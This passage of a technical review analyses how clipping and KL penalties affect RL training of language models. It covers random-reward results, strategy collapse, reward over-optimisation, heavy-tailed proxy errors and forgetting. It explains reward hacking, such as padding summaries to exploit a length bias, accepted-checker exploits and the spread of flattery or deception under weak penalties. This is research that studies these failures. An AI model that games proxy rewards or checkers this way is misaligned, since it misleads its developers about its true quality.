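Each AIME set has 30 problems, so BAPO's lead over GRPO is between a third of a problem and one problem. In another test, BAPO beat both GRPO and a fixed higher upper limit at every level of data staleness Xi and colleagues tried. All these scores are accuracies averaged over 16 samples. They show that the adaptive limits help performance, but they don't measure whether the model finds a wider range of solutions.

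*HTPO* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2026) exempts the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy from clipping in correct answers to hard prompts. It keeps their gradient even when the ratio passes the upper limit, but caps their weight at that limit. HTPO scored 8.6 points higher than DAPO on AIME 2024 and 6.7 points higher on AIME 2025, and its lead grew with the number of samples. The method also drops the gradients of some very predictable tokens and changes the penalties on wrong answers, so its lead can't be attributed to the exemption alone.

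### The dispute over random rewards

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Spurious Rewards* that random rewards can also raise a model's accuracy. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO, using several kinds of reward, and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Its accuracy before training was 49.4%.

| Responses that earned the reward | Change in accuracy, in points |
|---|---|
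| Those with the correct answer | +29.1 |
| Those that matched a wrong answer | +24.1 |
| A random half | +21.4 |
| Those with an answer in the required format | +13.8 |

Llama and OLMo models mostly gained nothing from the random and wrong-answer rewards, and some got worse.

Shao and colleagues proposed that random rewards help because clipping biases the updates in a consistent direction. Without clipping, the updates would cancel on average, even if most of the rewarded responses were correct, because GRPO subtracts the group's average reward. Clipping blocks only positive updates when a token's probability ratio is above the upper limit, which leaves a downward push, and only negative updates when the ratio is below the lower limit, which leaves an upward push. A very likely token can never pass the upper limit, because its probability cannot exceed 1, so clipping pushes it back up after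 a large fall but never down after a rise. Over many batches, this could make the model's already common behaviors more common.

One useful habit of this kind in Qwen2.5-Math-7B was writing Python code, which it could not run, and predicting the output itself. It did this in 65% of its responses, and these were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the others. Training on random rewards raised the share with code to as much as 95.6%. If both kinds of response had kept their accuracy, this shift would explain a little under half of the accuracy gain. Shao and colleagues also forced the original model to begin each response with a sentence about using Python, which alone raised its accuracy by 15.0 points.

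To test the role of clipping, Shao and colleagues removed it in three ways. In one run they switched it off in the code, and in the other two they changed the batch sizes so that each batch was used for only one update. The model trained with clipping improved and wrote more code, while the models trained without it did neither over 650 steps. But results varied widely across further unclipped runs with different random seeds, and some models improved by chance. Shao and colleagues left the mechanism to future work in the abstract of the first version, but name clipping as the explanation in the February 2026 version.

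Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same settings, doing several runs with clipping and several without, and got the opposite result. Accuracy often rose without clipping and sometimes fell with it. Clipping never affected more than 0.2% of tokens. If accuracy can improve without clipping, then clipping isn't necessary for the gains, though it could still contribute to some of them.

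They also give a less convincing theoretical argument. They calculate that the unclipped part of the objective is at least 17 times as large as the correction from the upper limit, and conclude that clipping can't provide a useful signal. But under random rewards the unclipped part is noise that averages to zero. Over $n$ independent updates, this noise grows with $\sqrt{n}$ while a constant bias grows with $n$, so a bias 17 times smaller could match the noise after about 300 updates.

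The two groups that measured entropy agree that training on random rewards with ordinary clipping reduces it. Park and colleagues suggest that this reduction is the main effect of such training and may improve reasoning. However, both entropy and accuracy rose in Chen and colleagues' unclipped runs, which counts against that explanation.

Chen and colleagues' own explanation is that stronger models benefit more. Their calculation starts from a group of $G$ responses, of which $n_c$ are correct. Compared with true rewards, random rewards cost the correct responses an average total advantage of

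$$\frac{n_c\,(G-n_c)}{G}.$$

With 16 responses, this loss is 4 when half are correct and 1.75 when 14 are correct, but it is also 1.75 when only two are correct. In every case, the loss equals the total advantage that true rewards would have given the correct responses, so their average advantage is zero. The calculation helps explain why accuracy fluctuates less in strong models, but not why accuracy would rise.

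The experiments suggest a model's strength matters. A Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps of unclipped training on random rewards, but its gradients exploded around step 150 and its accuracy dropped sharply. The model made similar gains with clipping. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which had improved on an easier training set, made no real progress when Chen and colleagues trained it on past AIME problems.

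Another possible explanation is that Qwen had already seen the test problems. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of work on faulty rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems from 60% of their text, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) tested this explanation with newly generated arithmetic problems that no model could have memorised. Correct rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B's performance on these problems, but training with random or wrong rewards was unstable. Shao and colleagues' results also fit this explanation. Random rewards added 10.2 points on AIME 2024, but on AIME 2025, which was written after the models' training data ended, the gains from rewards other than the correct one ranged from −0.4 to 4.5 points.

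Chen and colleagues reply that the distilled Llama model improved too. That is weak evidence against contamination, because they also report that both its base model and its teacher show signs of having seen MATH-500. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B is better evidence, because it may also have seen the test but didn't make similar gains. Memorised problems might therefore help but not be enough on their own. Contamination also explains only what the model is able to recall. Something in training must still make it recall more, and clipping, chance drift or a change of answer format could each do this.

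Some of the improvement may have come from a low starting score. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the baseline scores in several reinforcement learning papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official or standardised results and argued that the papers' baselines were too low. Shao and colleagues themselves found the untrained model so sensitive to its prompt that meaningless placeholder text could sometimes raise its score. *Checking the Checkers* concludes that the cause is unresolved because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings.

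### How a KL penalty can favour one solution

A KL penalty pulls a sharpened policy back towards the reference model, but the policy it leads to can still give nearly all its probability to one kind of answer. Dividing the optimal probabilities of two responses $a$ and $b$ gives

$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)}\;\exp\!\left(\frac{r(a)-r(b)}{\beta}\right).$$

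Responses with equal rewards keep their relative probabilities from the reference model, so a correct solution that starts 100 times rarer than another stays 100 times rarer, however weak the penalty is. The same is true of the forward-KL optimum, which training approaches when K3 is used in the loss.

A small $\beta$ magnifies even slight differences in reward. At $\beta = 0.01$, an extra reward of 0.05 multiplies a response's probability relative to another's by 148. For the two solutions above to be equally likely, the rarer one would need an extra reward of about 0.046, and a change of 0.023 in either direction would make one of them ten times as likely as the other. With a small $\beta$, the objective therefore favours several solutions only if their rewards almost exactly offset the differences in their reference probabilities.

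Removing the penalty doesn't solve the problem, because every mixture of correct solutions is then equally good under the objective, and nothing in it protects a method that becomes rare by chance during sampling. The penalty does protect such a method, but at $\beta = 0.001$ the bonus for a rare method is tiny next to GRPO's advantages and has an effect only when the model samples that method.

Replacing the reference model during training, as DeepSeek did for DeepSeek-R1, weakens this protection further. The penalty then pulls the policy toward the new, lower probability of any method that has become rare. If training converges between replacements, each period multiplies the probabilities by $\exp(r/\beta)$, so ten periods lead to the same policy as one period with a coefficient of $\beta/10$. Replacing the reference lets the policy keep improving, but it can't restore variety the policy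 has already lost.

Some long runs have nevertheless used a KL penalty to maintain exploration. ProRL, a 2025 project on prolonged reinforcement learning, combined a higher upper clipping limit with a KL penalty in the loss to stabilise entropy. Park and colleagues cite it as evidence that reinforcement learning can add abilities the base model lacked. A higher upper limit raises entropy by itself, so success with the combination doesn't show how much the penalty contributed.

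### When a model loses whole strategies

Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, study variety at the level of methods instead of tokens. They group responses by how training on one affects another. If $U_i$ is the gradient of response $i$'s log-probability, an update on response $j$ changes that log-probability by about

$$\eta\,A_j\,U_i^{\top}U_j.$$

Two responses belong to the same strategy if updates on one raise the probability of the other and updates on the remaining responses affect both similarly. On MATH-500, responses that a separate language model labelled as using the same solution method were much more strongly coupled than responses labelled as using different methods.

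In their explanation of collapse, training concentrates probability on one strategy because strategies that already earn more reward gain probability at the expense of the others. Accuracy eventually falls because a model needs several strategies to solve a varied set of problems. They tested five training methods, including two with a penalty towards a reference model, one using KL and the other using the Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence, a symmetric relative of KL. On the 2026 AIME, all five eventually collapsed in both model families they tried. The table gives accuracies for Qwen3-4B, averaged over four samples per problem.

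| Training | AIME 2026 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.3% | 21.6% | 62.5% |
| GRPO | 43.3% | 40.0% | 81.6% |
| DAPO | 43.3% | 40.8% | 84.3% |
| GSPO | 41.6% | 38.3% | 79.8% |
| GRPO with a KL penalty | 43.3% | 40.0% | 82.2% |
| GRPO with a JS penalty | 40.0% | 43.3% | 81.8% |
| Mesh Learning | 56.7% | 48.3% | 86.8% |

DAPO's higher upper clipping limit counteracts the loss of token entropy, but it didn't prevent the collapse. More varied token choices evidently don't guarantee that a model keeps several methods.

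Huang and colleagues prove that the optimal policy under a KL penalty puts almost all its probability on one strategy if the best strategy's reward exceeds the second-best's by enough relative to $\beta$. With four strategies that start out equally likely, the best one reaches 99% once the gap exceeds $5.7\beta$. The required gap is 0.006 at $\beta = 0.001$ and 0.28 at $\beta = 0.05$. A strong enough penalty would therefore preserve all four strategies but reduce the expected reward somewhat.

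The theorem's conclusion depends on treating each strategy as a unit with a fixed reward. Suppose one strategy succeeds 60% of the time and another 59%. If training can only shift probability between the strategies, the difference of 0.01 at $\beta = 0.001$ multiplies the first strategy's probability relative to the second by about 22,000. If training can also suppress the wrong responses within each strategy, the optimum for whole responses changes this relative probability by a factor of only 60/59. Real models presumably fall between these extremes, since they can improve a strategy but can't perfectly separate its successes from its failures.

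Mesh Learning, Huang and colleagues' remedy, gives the model hints towards four different solution methods for each training problem and adds a penalty when some become more likely by a larger factor than others, relative to the model before reinforcement learning. Unlike an ordinary KL penalty, it is zero if all the methods become more likely by the same factor, so it doesn't stop them from improving together. Adding the hints to the other training methods brought little or no benefit, which suggests that the balancing penalty is essential. With 128 samples per problem, Mesh Learning's lead on AIME 2026 reached 32.6 points for Qwen3-4B, more than twice its lead in average accuracy.

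This is good evidence that preserving different methods helps a model solve more problems, but weaker evidence that losing them causes every late collapse, since Qi and colleagues' minimal mask prevented a collapse without doing anything to protect different methods. Huang and colleagues also propose a warning index based on how similar the gradients of different responses are. In their GRPO run, the index crossed its alarm threshold early in training, well before accuracy fell, so an alarm gives little indication of when a collapse will come.

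## Experiments on reward hacking, forgetting and other changes in behaviour

A model can learn the wrong thing even when training is stable and its outputs stay varied. The reward is usually a proxy, an imperfect measure of what the developers want. Reward hacking means raising the proxy by exploiting its errors. Over-optimisation begins when the true quality of the responses starts to fall while the proxy keeps rising. Preventing this was one of the main reasons for adding a KL penalty to language-model training, so most of the experiments vary the penalty rather than the clipping range.

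### Over-optimised summaries

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained GPT-3 models to summarise Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens. They fitted a reward model to human comparisons of summaries and then ran PPO with the KL penalty in the reward, as Ziegler and colleagues had done.

"Learning to summarize from human feedback" tested how far policies could be optimised against the reward model by training them with a range of values of $\beta$. Human labellers compared each policy's summaries with those written by the posts' authors. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With more optimisation, the reward model predicted further gains while the labellers liked the summaries less, and eventually its predictions were anti-correlated with human preferences. One policy reached a KL divergence of 250 from its starting point, which is more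 than 5 nats per token. At that distance, a typical sampled token is at least 180 times as likely as it was under the reference model.

The 6.7-billion-parameter reward model was biased towards longer summaries. When labellers improved a summary by making it shorter, other people preferred the new version 76.4% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. A policy can exploit that bias by writing longer summaries. Over-optimisation also occurs with rewards that aren't learned. When summaries were selected by ROUGE, a formula that counts word overlap with a reference text, quality peaked sooner and at a lower level than when they were selected by a reward model.

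Lowering $\beta$ weakens the pull towards the reference model and also lets the policy end up further from it. The experiment therefore shows that quality falls when the policy is far from the reference model, but not whether the penalty does anything besides limit that distance.

### A gold model in place of people

Separating those effects takes far more measurements than human labellers can affordably provide. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the labellers with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its score as the truth. They used the gold model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained proxy models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of those pairs. They optimised policies against the proxies and could measure the gold score at any point in that training.

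They plotted the scores against $d$, the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. With the initial policy's average score set to zero, the gold score under PPO followed

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d),$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to the data. The curve peaks at $d = e^{a/b-1}$ and returns to zero at $d = e^{a/b}$. The KL divergence at the second point is $e^2$, or about 7.4, times that at the first. If the gold score peaks at 20 nats, for example, all of the improvement has gone by about 148 nats. The formula can't be right very close to the start, where its slope is infinite, but it fitted the rest of the curve well.

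Gao and colleagues also tested best-of-n sampling, which draws $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. This method requires no training, and its KL divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$. The gold score followed $d\,(a - b\,d)$, with different constants. They chose the formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, or 5.9 nats, and it correctly predicted the scores up to $n = 60{,}000$, or 10 nats.

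PPO needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same gold score, and also to over-optimise. The same KL divergence can therefore reflect different amounts of optimisation under different methods. A policy can move far from the reference model in ways unrelated to reward, and a small, targeted change can alter its behaviour considerably.

A larger policy was no more prone to over-optimisation. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from training than a 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started with a higher score, but both reached their peak gold score at nearly the same KL divergence. Larger proxy reward models and more preference data raised the gold score that training could reach.

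### The KL penalty as early stopping

Most of these PPO runs had no KL penalty. Gao and colleagues added one in runs where the policy and the proxy model each had 1.2 billion parameters, and the gold score at any given distance from the initial policy didn't measurably change. The penalty made the run settle at a shorter distance, much like stopping the unpenalised run earlier.

The proxy score, however, was higher with the penalty at the same distance, so the gap between the proxy and gold scores was wider. The theory predicts the higher proxy score, because the exponential-tilt optimum earns the most proxy reward possible at its distance from the reference model. Without a penalty, some of the KL comes from changes that the proxy doesn't reward. The theory doesn't predict the gold score, and getting more proxy reward from the same KL evidently didn't improve it.

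In practice, a penalty still differs from early stopping because it can hold a policy near a chosen distance while training continues, whereas without a penalty the developer has to stop training at the right moment. Both methods require the developer to know which distance is safe, which is hard to find out without a gold model. Gao and colleagues also warn that the result may be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, and they tested it at only one combination of model sizes.

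They note in their discussion that PPO's surrogate objective slows the policy's movement away from its own recent versions, which also slows its divergence from the initial policy. This indirect restraint appeared to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit KL penalty, and they didn't know why. They didn't compare runs with different clipping ranges, so their remark is a reason to do that experiment but not much evidence about its result.

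### Why reward grows with the square root of KL

At large distances, the proxy score in these experiments grew roughly in proportion to $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$. Bai and colleagues had reported the same pattern earlier in 2022, as Gao and colleagues note. A simple model explains it. Suppose the rewards of the reference model's responses follow a normal curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. The cheapest way to raise the average reward by $\Delta$ is to shift the whole curve, which costs

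$$\mathrm{KL} = \frac{\Delta^2}{2\sigma^2}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta = \sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}.$$

Two nats buy an improvement of two standard deviations, and it takes eight nats to buy four.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, extend this model to ask how much KL a given amount of preference data can support. If $M$ is the number of comparisons, $K$ the permitted divergence and $p$ the fraction of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt, the true improvement is at most

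$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The useful KL budget grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, $M$, because $M$ comparisons cover at most $2M$ responses, of which about $2pM$ are relevant to the prompt. The labels give no information about other responses, so at best the policy picks the top one of $2pM$ random draws, and the expected maximum of normal draws grows very slowly with their number. With $pM = 1{,}000$, the useful budget is 7.6 nats and the largest possible gain is 3.9 standard deviations. Ten times as much data raises the budget to 9.9 nats and the gain to 4.5 standard deviations. KL beyond the budget brings no further guaranteed gain and exposes the policy to the proxy's errors.

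The model assumes that the rewards of different responses are independent, although a real reward model can generalise from one response to similar ones. Aouad and colleagues trained proxy reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 pairs labelled by a 70-billion-parameter gold model. The square-root-of-logarithm formula still explained 97% to 99% of the variation in performance. They optimised with best-of-n and direct reweighting of sampled responses, so the experiments concern the distance from the reference model and don't test how PPO reaches that distance.

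*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall in methods that train directly on preference data, without PPO or a separate reward model. The curve that Gao and colleagues found for PPO also fitted these methods when GPT-4's judgements were used in place of the gold score, although a quadratic in $d$ fitted about equally well. Correcting the objective for response length didn't remove the over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

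### When a tiny divergence allows a huge error

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a policy can be unsafe even when it is close to the reference model, although the results so far suggest that such policies are fairly safe. They write the proxy reward as the true quality plus an error, and study the case where the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference model. This means that the probability of exceeding a threshold $t$ falls more slowly than any exponential function of $t$, so extreme values are less rare than they would be under an exponential distribution.

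In that case, for any target reward and any KL limit above zero, some policy reaches the target within the limit. The policy behaves like the reference model nearly all the time and occasionally produces a response whose reward exceeds $t$. If it does this with probability $c/t$, the average reward rises by at least about $c$. The cost is approximately

$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{c}{t\,\bar F(t)},$$

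where $\bar F(t)$ is the reference model's probability of exceeding $t$. As $t$ grows, the extreme responses become rarer under the reference model, but the policy also needs them less often. With a heavy tail, the second effect wins and the cost goes to zero.

The table shows the KL divergence needed to raise the average reward by at least about 10. The heavy tail is $\bar F(t) = t^{-3}$ and the light tail is $\bar F(t) = e^{-t}$.

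| Reward threshold $t$ | How often the policy exceeds it | KL, heavy tail | KL, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 nats | 9.9 nats |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.0024 nats | 10.0 nats |

When the error in the proxy reward has a heavy tail, no value of $\beta$ gives the penalised objective a maximum. The exponential-tilt formula also fails, because its normalising constant is infinite. Kwa and colleagues also show that if true quality has a light tail, average quality can't rise much while the KL divergence is tiny. Almost all of the gain in proxy reward then comes from the error, and the policy is no better than the reference model.

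The theorem applies to language models as well as to abstract distributions because adding a token has a deterministic outcome and the reward depends only on the finished text. Any distribution over complete responses therefore corresponds to some policy.

### Light tails and independent errors

Kwa and colleagues also give conditions under which the KL penalty works. If the error is light-tailed and independent of true quality, then weakening the penalty raises true quality without limit, provided that quality itself has no upper limit. The exponential tilt shows why. It multiplies each response's probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$, and when $r$ is the sum of quality and error this splits into one factor for each. The quality factor is the same as it would be with a perfect reward. For example, if quality and error are independent normal variables with a standard deviation of 1 and $\beta$ is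 0.5, average quality rises by 2, average error also rises by 2, and the policy pays 4 nats instead of the 2 that a perfect reward would have cost. (The tails have to be a little lighter than the theorem's definition requires. An exponential tail counts as light, but once $\beta$ is small enough the objective again has no maximum.)

Under these conditions the gold score could never fall, yet it did fall in the experiments with gold models. Either those proxies had heavy-tailed errors or their errors depended on quality. Kwa and colleagues favour the second explanation and show that even a mild dependence is enough to break the guarantee. Let quality be normal with a standard deviation of 1. Responses within one standard deviation of the average have a normal error with variance 4, and all others have no error. The proxy is right on average at every level of quality. Under strict selection,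 though, the highest scores nearly all belong to middling responses with large errors, so average quality can't keep rising. (They give its limit as 0. It is 1, because the selection still favours the best of the middling responses.)

The gold score can fall below its starting level only if the responses with the largest errors are worse than average. That seems plausible when a reward model has learned a shortcut. For instance, padding a summary to exploit a preference for length raises its reward-model score but makes the summary worse.

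### Do real reward models have heavy tails?

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the score distributions of two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and the other Starling 7B-alpha. Starling's scores for 16,000 responses from Llama 7B-chat were approximately normally distributed, as were the smaller model's scores for 30,000 sequences of random tokens. It was unclear whether Starling's scores for random tokens were heavy-tailed, but a policy that writes random tokens poorly represents a language model.

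Sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail of the reward distribution, so the researchers also searched for high-scoring token sequences with a method designed to find adversarial inputs. The best sequence was so improbable that a policy using it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from Llama 7B-chat and gain less than 0.03 in average reward. Ordinary selection of good responses gains far more at 13 nats. The search found no sign of a heavy tail in these reward models, but it covered too few of the possible sequences to rule one out.

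Even with a heavy tail, training might not find the dangerous policies. PPO can only reinforce responses that it samples, and in the table above, the reference model exceeds a reward of 1,000 once in a billion responses. However, training could reach those policies through gradually more extreme responses. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that both reward and divergence would grow during training, which could still allow real improvement.

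A verifiable reward of 0 or 1 is bounded, so the theorem doesn't apply to it, but exploits are still possible when the checker accepts something it shouldn't. If the reference model uses such an exploit with probability $q$, using it every time adds $\log(1/q)$ nats of KL divergence, which the penalty multiplies by $\beta$. For an exploit with a reference probability of one in a billion, the penalty at $\beta = 0.001$ is about 0.02, while the possible reward is 1. A penalty that small offers almost no protection once the model has discovered the exploit. Lambert's *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets* nevertheless describes verifiable rewards as much less prone to over-optimisation than reward models, and gives this as a reason why the KL penalty now plays a smaller role.

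### A penalty that grows faster

The KL penalty is vulnerable to rare, extreme responses because it depends on the logarithm of the probability ratio. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, propose the chi-squared divergence instead:

$$\chi^2(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} - 1\right].$$

A response that has become 100 times as likely as under the reference model contributes 4.6 to the KL average and 99 to the chi-squared average. The two divergences differ greatly for the policies in the heavy-tail table. The first policy has a KL divergence of 0.15 and a chi-squared divergence of about 100,000.

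The proposal rests on a definition of a reasonable proxy. Laidlaw and colleagues require only that the proxy correlate with the true reward on the reference model's own behaviour, with some correlation $r$ above zero. They count a policy as reward hacking if optimising the proxy leaves its true reward below the reference model's. Measuring both rewards in standard deviations under the reference model, they prove that

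$$\text{true gain} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\Big(\text{proxy gain} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\Big).$$

With a correlation of 0.8, a proxy gain of 2 and a chi-squared divergence of 4, the true gain is at least 1. If the divergence is 16 instead, the bound falls to −0.5 and no longer rules out reward hacking. Unlike the independence assumption above, the correlation could be estimated from a sample of responses with trusted labels.

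They tested both penalties on language models, with a large reward model as the true reward and a smaller one as the proxy. The table gives the median and standard deviation of the true reward over five runs at the best coefficient for each penalty.

| Policy | True reward |
|---|---|
| Reference model | 16.37 |
| Trained without a penalty | 9.16 ± 0.80 |
| Trained with a KL penalty | 16.81 ± 0.27 |
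| Trained with a chi-squared penalty | 16.94 ± 0.07 |

Using a penalty mattered far more than which penalty was used. Without one, the policy ended up much worse than the model it started from. The chi-squared penalty beat the KL penalty by 0.13, which is less than the spread between runs with the KL penalty, although runs with the chi-squared penalty were more consistent. Choosing the best coefficient also requires the true reward, which a developer wouldn't normally have.

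These results are compatible with the finding that a KL penalty acts like early stopping. Laidlaw and colleagues compared penalised policies with an unpenalised one that had gone far past its peak. They didn't compare policies at equal distances from the reference model, the comparison in which Gao and colleagues saw no benefit from the penalty.

What the penalty measured also mattered in other environments. A simulated insulin controller with a KL penalty on its individual decisions learned to give slightly less insulin each time, because the proxy reward counted the cost of insulin. Each decision stayed close to the reference policy's, but glucose levels drifted far outside the healthy range. The best true reward with this penalty was about −73,400, slightly below the reference policy's −72,600. A chi-squared penalty on the states and actions the controller reached gave about −47,600. For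 a chatbot that writes a single response, measuring individual decisions is equivalent to measuring the states and actions reached, because the response is the whole interaction. The two could differ for a model that uses tools over many steps, where a small change in each action can lead to a very different situation.

### Forgetting without an explicit penalty

Training on a new task can also damage abilities that the reward doesn't measure. A KL penalty should limit this forgetting, but in *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found that reinforcement learning causes little forgetting even without one. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions and tool use by either supervised fine-tuning or GRPO with a right-or-wrong reward and no KL penalty. They tested the models on unrelated benchmarks, including general knowledge, instruction following and programming.

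Each method can improve more on a new task at the expense of old ones, so the researchers trained dozens of models with different settings and compared each method's best trade-offs. With GRPO, performance on the old tasks barely changed as performance on the new task improved. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar accuracy on the new task but lost much more on the old ones, and in mathematics even small gains came with sharp losses.

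Models forgot more when the KL divergence between the original and trained models, measured on prompts from the new task, was larger. Shenfeld and colleagues examined this most closely in a small image classifier that they could train to convergence many times. The classifier had to label a handwritten digit with any digit of the same parity, so many solutions were equally correct. They measured forgetting on pictures of clothing that it had learned to classify earlier. A curve based on the KL divergence with the original model first explained 96% of the variation in forgetting. With the distributions swapped, it explained 93%, and the best measure of change in the network's weights explained 58%. The relationship was weaker in the language models, where the KL divergence explained 71% of the variation.

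A further test on the digit task makes the KL explanation more convincing than the correlation alone. It used supervised fine-tuning on the correct labels that required the smallest KL divergence from the original model, and the resulting model forgot less than the one trained by reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning therefore has no special protection against forgetting. It tends to find solutions close to the original model, and supervised fine-tuning can forget less when its labels keep the model even closer.

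The tendency comes from training on the model's own responses. To separate this cause from the use of wrong answers as negative examples, Shenfeld and colleagues trained on the science questions with four methods. A version of policy-gradient training that learned only from correct responses behaved much like GRPO. SimPO, which learns from both correct and incorrect responses taken from other sources, behaved like supervised fine-tuning.

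Their theory explains the effect for a reward that depends only on whether a response is right or wrong. Sampling from a model and discarding every wrong response gives the distribution with the smallest KL divergence from the original among all those that are always right. If the model starts with a 20% success rate, that divergence is $\log 5$, or 1.6 nats. The policy that maximises the KL-penalised objective also approaches this distribution as $\beta$ shrinks to zero. However, the proof is for training that repeatedly reweights the samples and fits the model to the result, and ordinary gradient steps may not end at the same distribution. In a model with one logit per response, if one correct answer is three times as likely as another correct answer, its logit rises three times as much on average, so the ratio between their probabilities grows. In the closest distribution, the ratio would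 stay at three.

Shenfeld and colleagues didn't test an explicit KL penalty, so their results don't show that one is useless against forgetting. The results also don't show what clipping contributes, because the experiments leave out reinforcement learning on data from older policies, where clipping has the largest role. They also note that the relationship hasn't been tested at the largest scales.

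Older evidence suggests that a KL penalty may not be enough to prevent forgetting. InstructGPT's developers used one, but Lambert recounts that they also added gradients from ordinary pretraining text to repair losses on public language benchmarks. The penalty is computed on the prompts used in reinforcement learning, so it restrains behaviour on other kinds of prompt only indirectly.

### Traits that the reward doesn't name

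A gold score or a benchmark average can fall without revealing why. The model might have become more flattering, more deceptive, less readable or simply worse at the task. To see how a KL penalty affects any one of these traits, let $f(y)$ be 1 if a response shows the trait and 0 otherwise. If a small update directly reweights whole responses, the share of responses with the trait changes by about

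$$\eta\,\big[\mathrm{Cov}(f, A) - \beta\,\mathrm{Cov}(f, \ell)\big].$$

The first covariance is positive if responses with the trait earn more reward than those without it. The second is positive if the trait has become more common than in the reference model. Suppose flattery appears in 1% of the reference model's responses and raises the reward by 0.1. With $\beta = 0.042$, the two terms cancel once flattery reaches 10%. With $\beta = 0.001$, flattery spreads to nearly every response. The penalty doesn't distinguish good changes from bad ones, so it would restrain honesty just as much if honesty were equally rare at first and earned the same reward.

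Unlike the KL penalty, clipping has no term that pulls a trait back to its original frequency. It could still affect which traits spread first, because the probability increases it blocks are mostly on unlikely tokens. A habit that depends on words the model rarely writes would then spread more slowly than one that uses common words. This could happen without anyone intending it, and it might not show in the reward curve.

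There is little direct evidence on how the KL penalty and clipping affect specific behaviours such as deception or sycophancy. The comparisons by Stiennon and colleagues, Gao and colleagues, and Laidlaw and colleagues vary the penalty but not the clipping range, and their overall scores don't separate these behaviours from other failures. The closest experiment to a behavioural test of clipping is the random-reward experiment, in which Shao and colleagues linked clipping to the spread of Python-style reasoning. Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment and disputed the result on accuracy, but their work doesn't settle whether clipping changes the style of reasoning.

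Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (3 December 2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduced Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for quantifying the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The framework may soon allow more precise measurements of individual traits. Comparing these measurements across matched runs with different values of $\beta$ and $\varepsilon$ could show whether the KL penalty or clipping changes which traits spread or only how fast they spread.

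## What developers report from large training runs

Developers state in technical reports which restraints they used in large training runs. These runs involve much bigger models than the controlled experiments and can last thousands of updates, but developers rarely vary one setting at a time. The reports are therefore better evidence of which settings work together than of what each one contributes.

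### Settings since 2022

OpenAI published all four settings for InstructGPT: the KL coefficient, its placement, the clipping range and the number of updates per batch. Later reports are less complete. The table includes Magistral, a reasoning model that Mistral AI released in 2025, and Olmo 3, a fully open model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). DeepSeek followed R1 with V3.2 and then with the models in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, describes its own variant of clipping in the *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026). A blank cell means that the report doesn't give the setting, though the developers may still have used it.

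| Date | Run | Reward | β | Placement | Limits on the rollout ratio | Updates per batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mar 2022 | InstructGPT | Learned | 0.02 | Reward | 0.8 and 1.2 | 8 |
| Feb 2024 | DeepSeekMath | Learned | 0.04 | Loss | | 1 |
| Jan 2025 | DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Verifiable | 0.001 | Loss | | 16 |
| Jan 2025 | DeepSeek-R1, first stage | Verifiable | 0.001 | Loss | ε = 10 | 16 |
| Mar 2025 | DAPO | Verifiable | None | | 0.8 and 1.28 | 16 |
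| Jun 2025 | MiniMax-M1 | Both | None | | Cap on the weight, no lower limit | 16 |
| Jun 2025 | Magistral | Verifiable | None | | Upper limit of 1.26 to 1.28 | 1 |
| Jul 2025 | Qwen's GSPO test | | | | 0.9997 and 1.0004, per response | 4 |
| Nov 2025 | Olmo 3 | Both | None | | Raised upper limit | |
| Dec 2025 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Both | Varies by subject | Loss | PPO's rule plus a response mask | More than 1 |
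| Feb 2026 | Kimi K2.5 | Both | None | | Mask on both sides | |
| Jun 2026 | DeepSeek-V4 specialists | Both | Close to earlier DeepSeek runs | | Close to earlier DeepSeek runs | |

The values of β aren't directly comparable. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which enlarges the effect of the task reward but not of a KL penalty in the loss, so a β of 0.001 gives an even weaker penalty, relative to the reward, than it would without the division.

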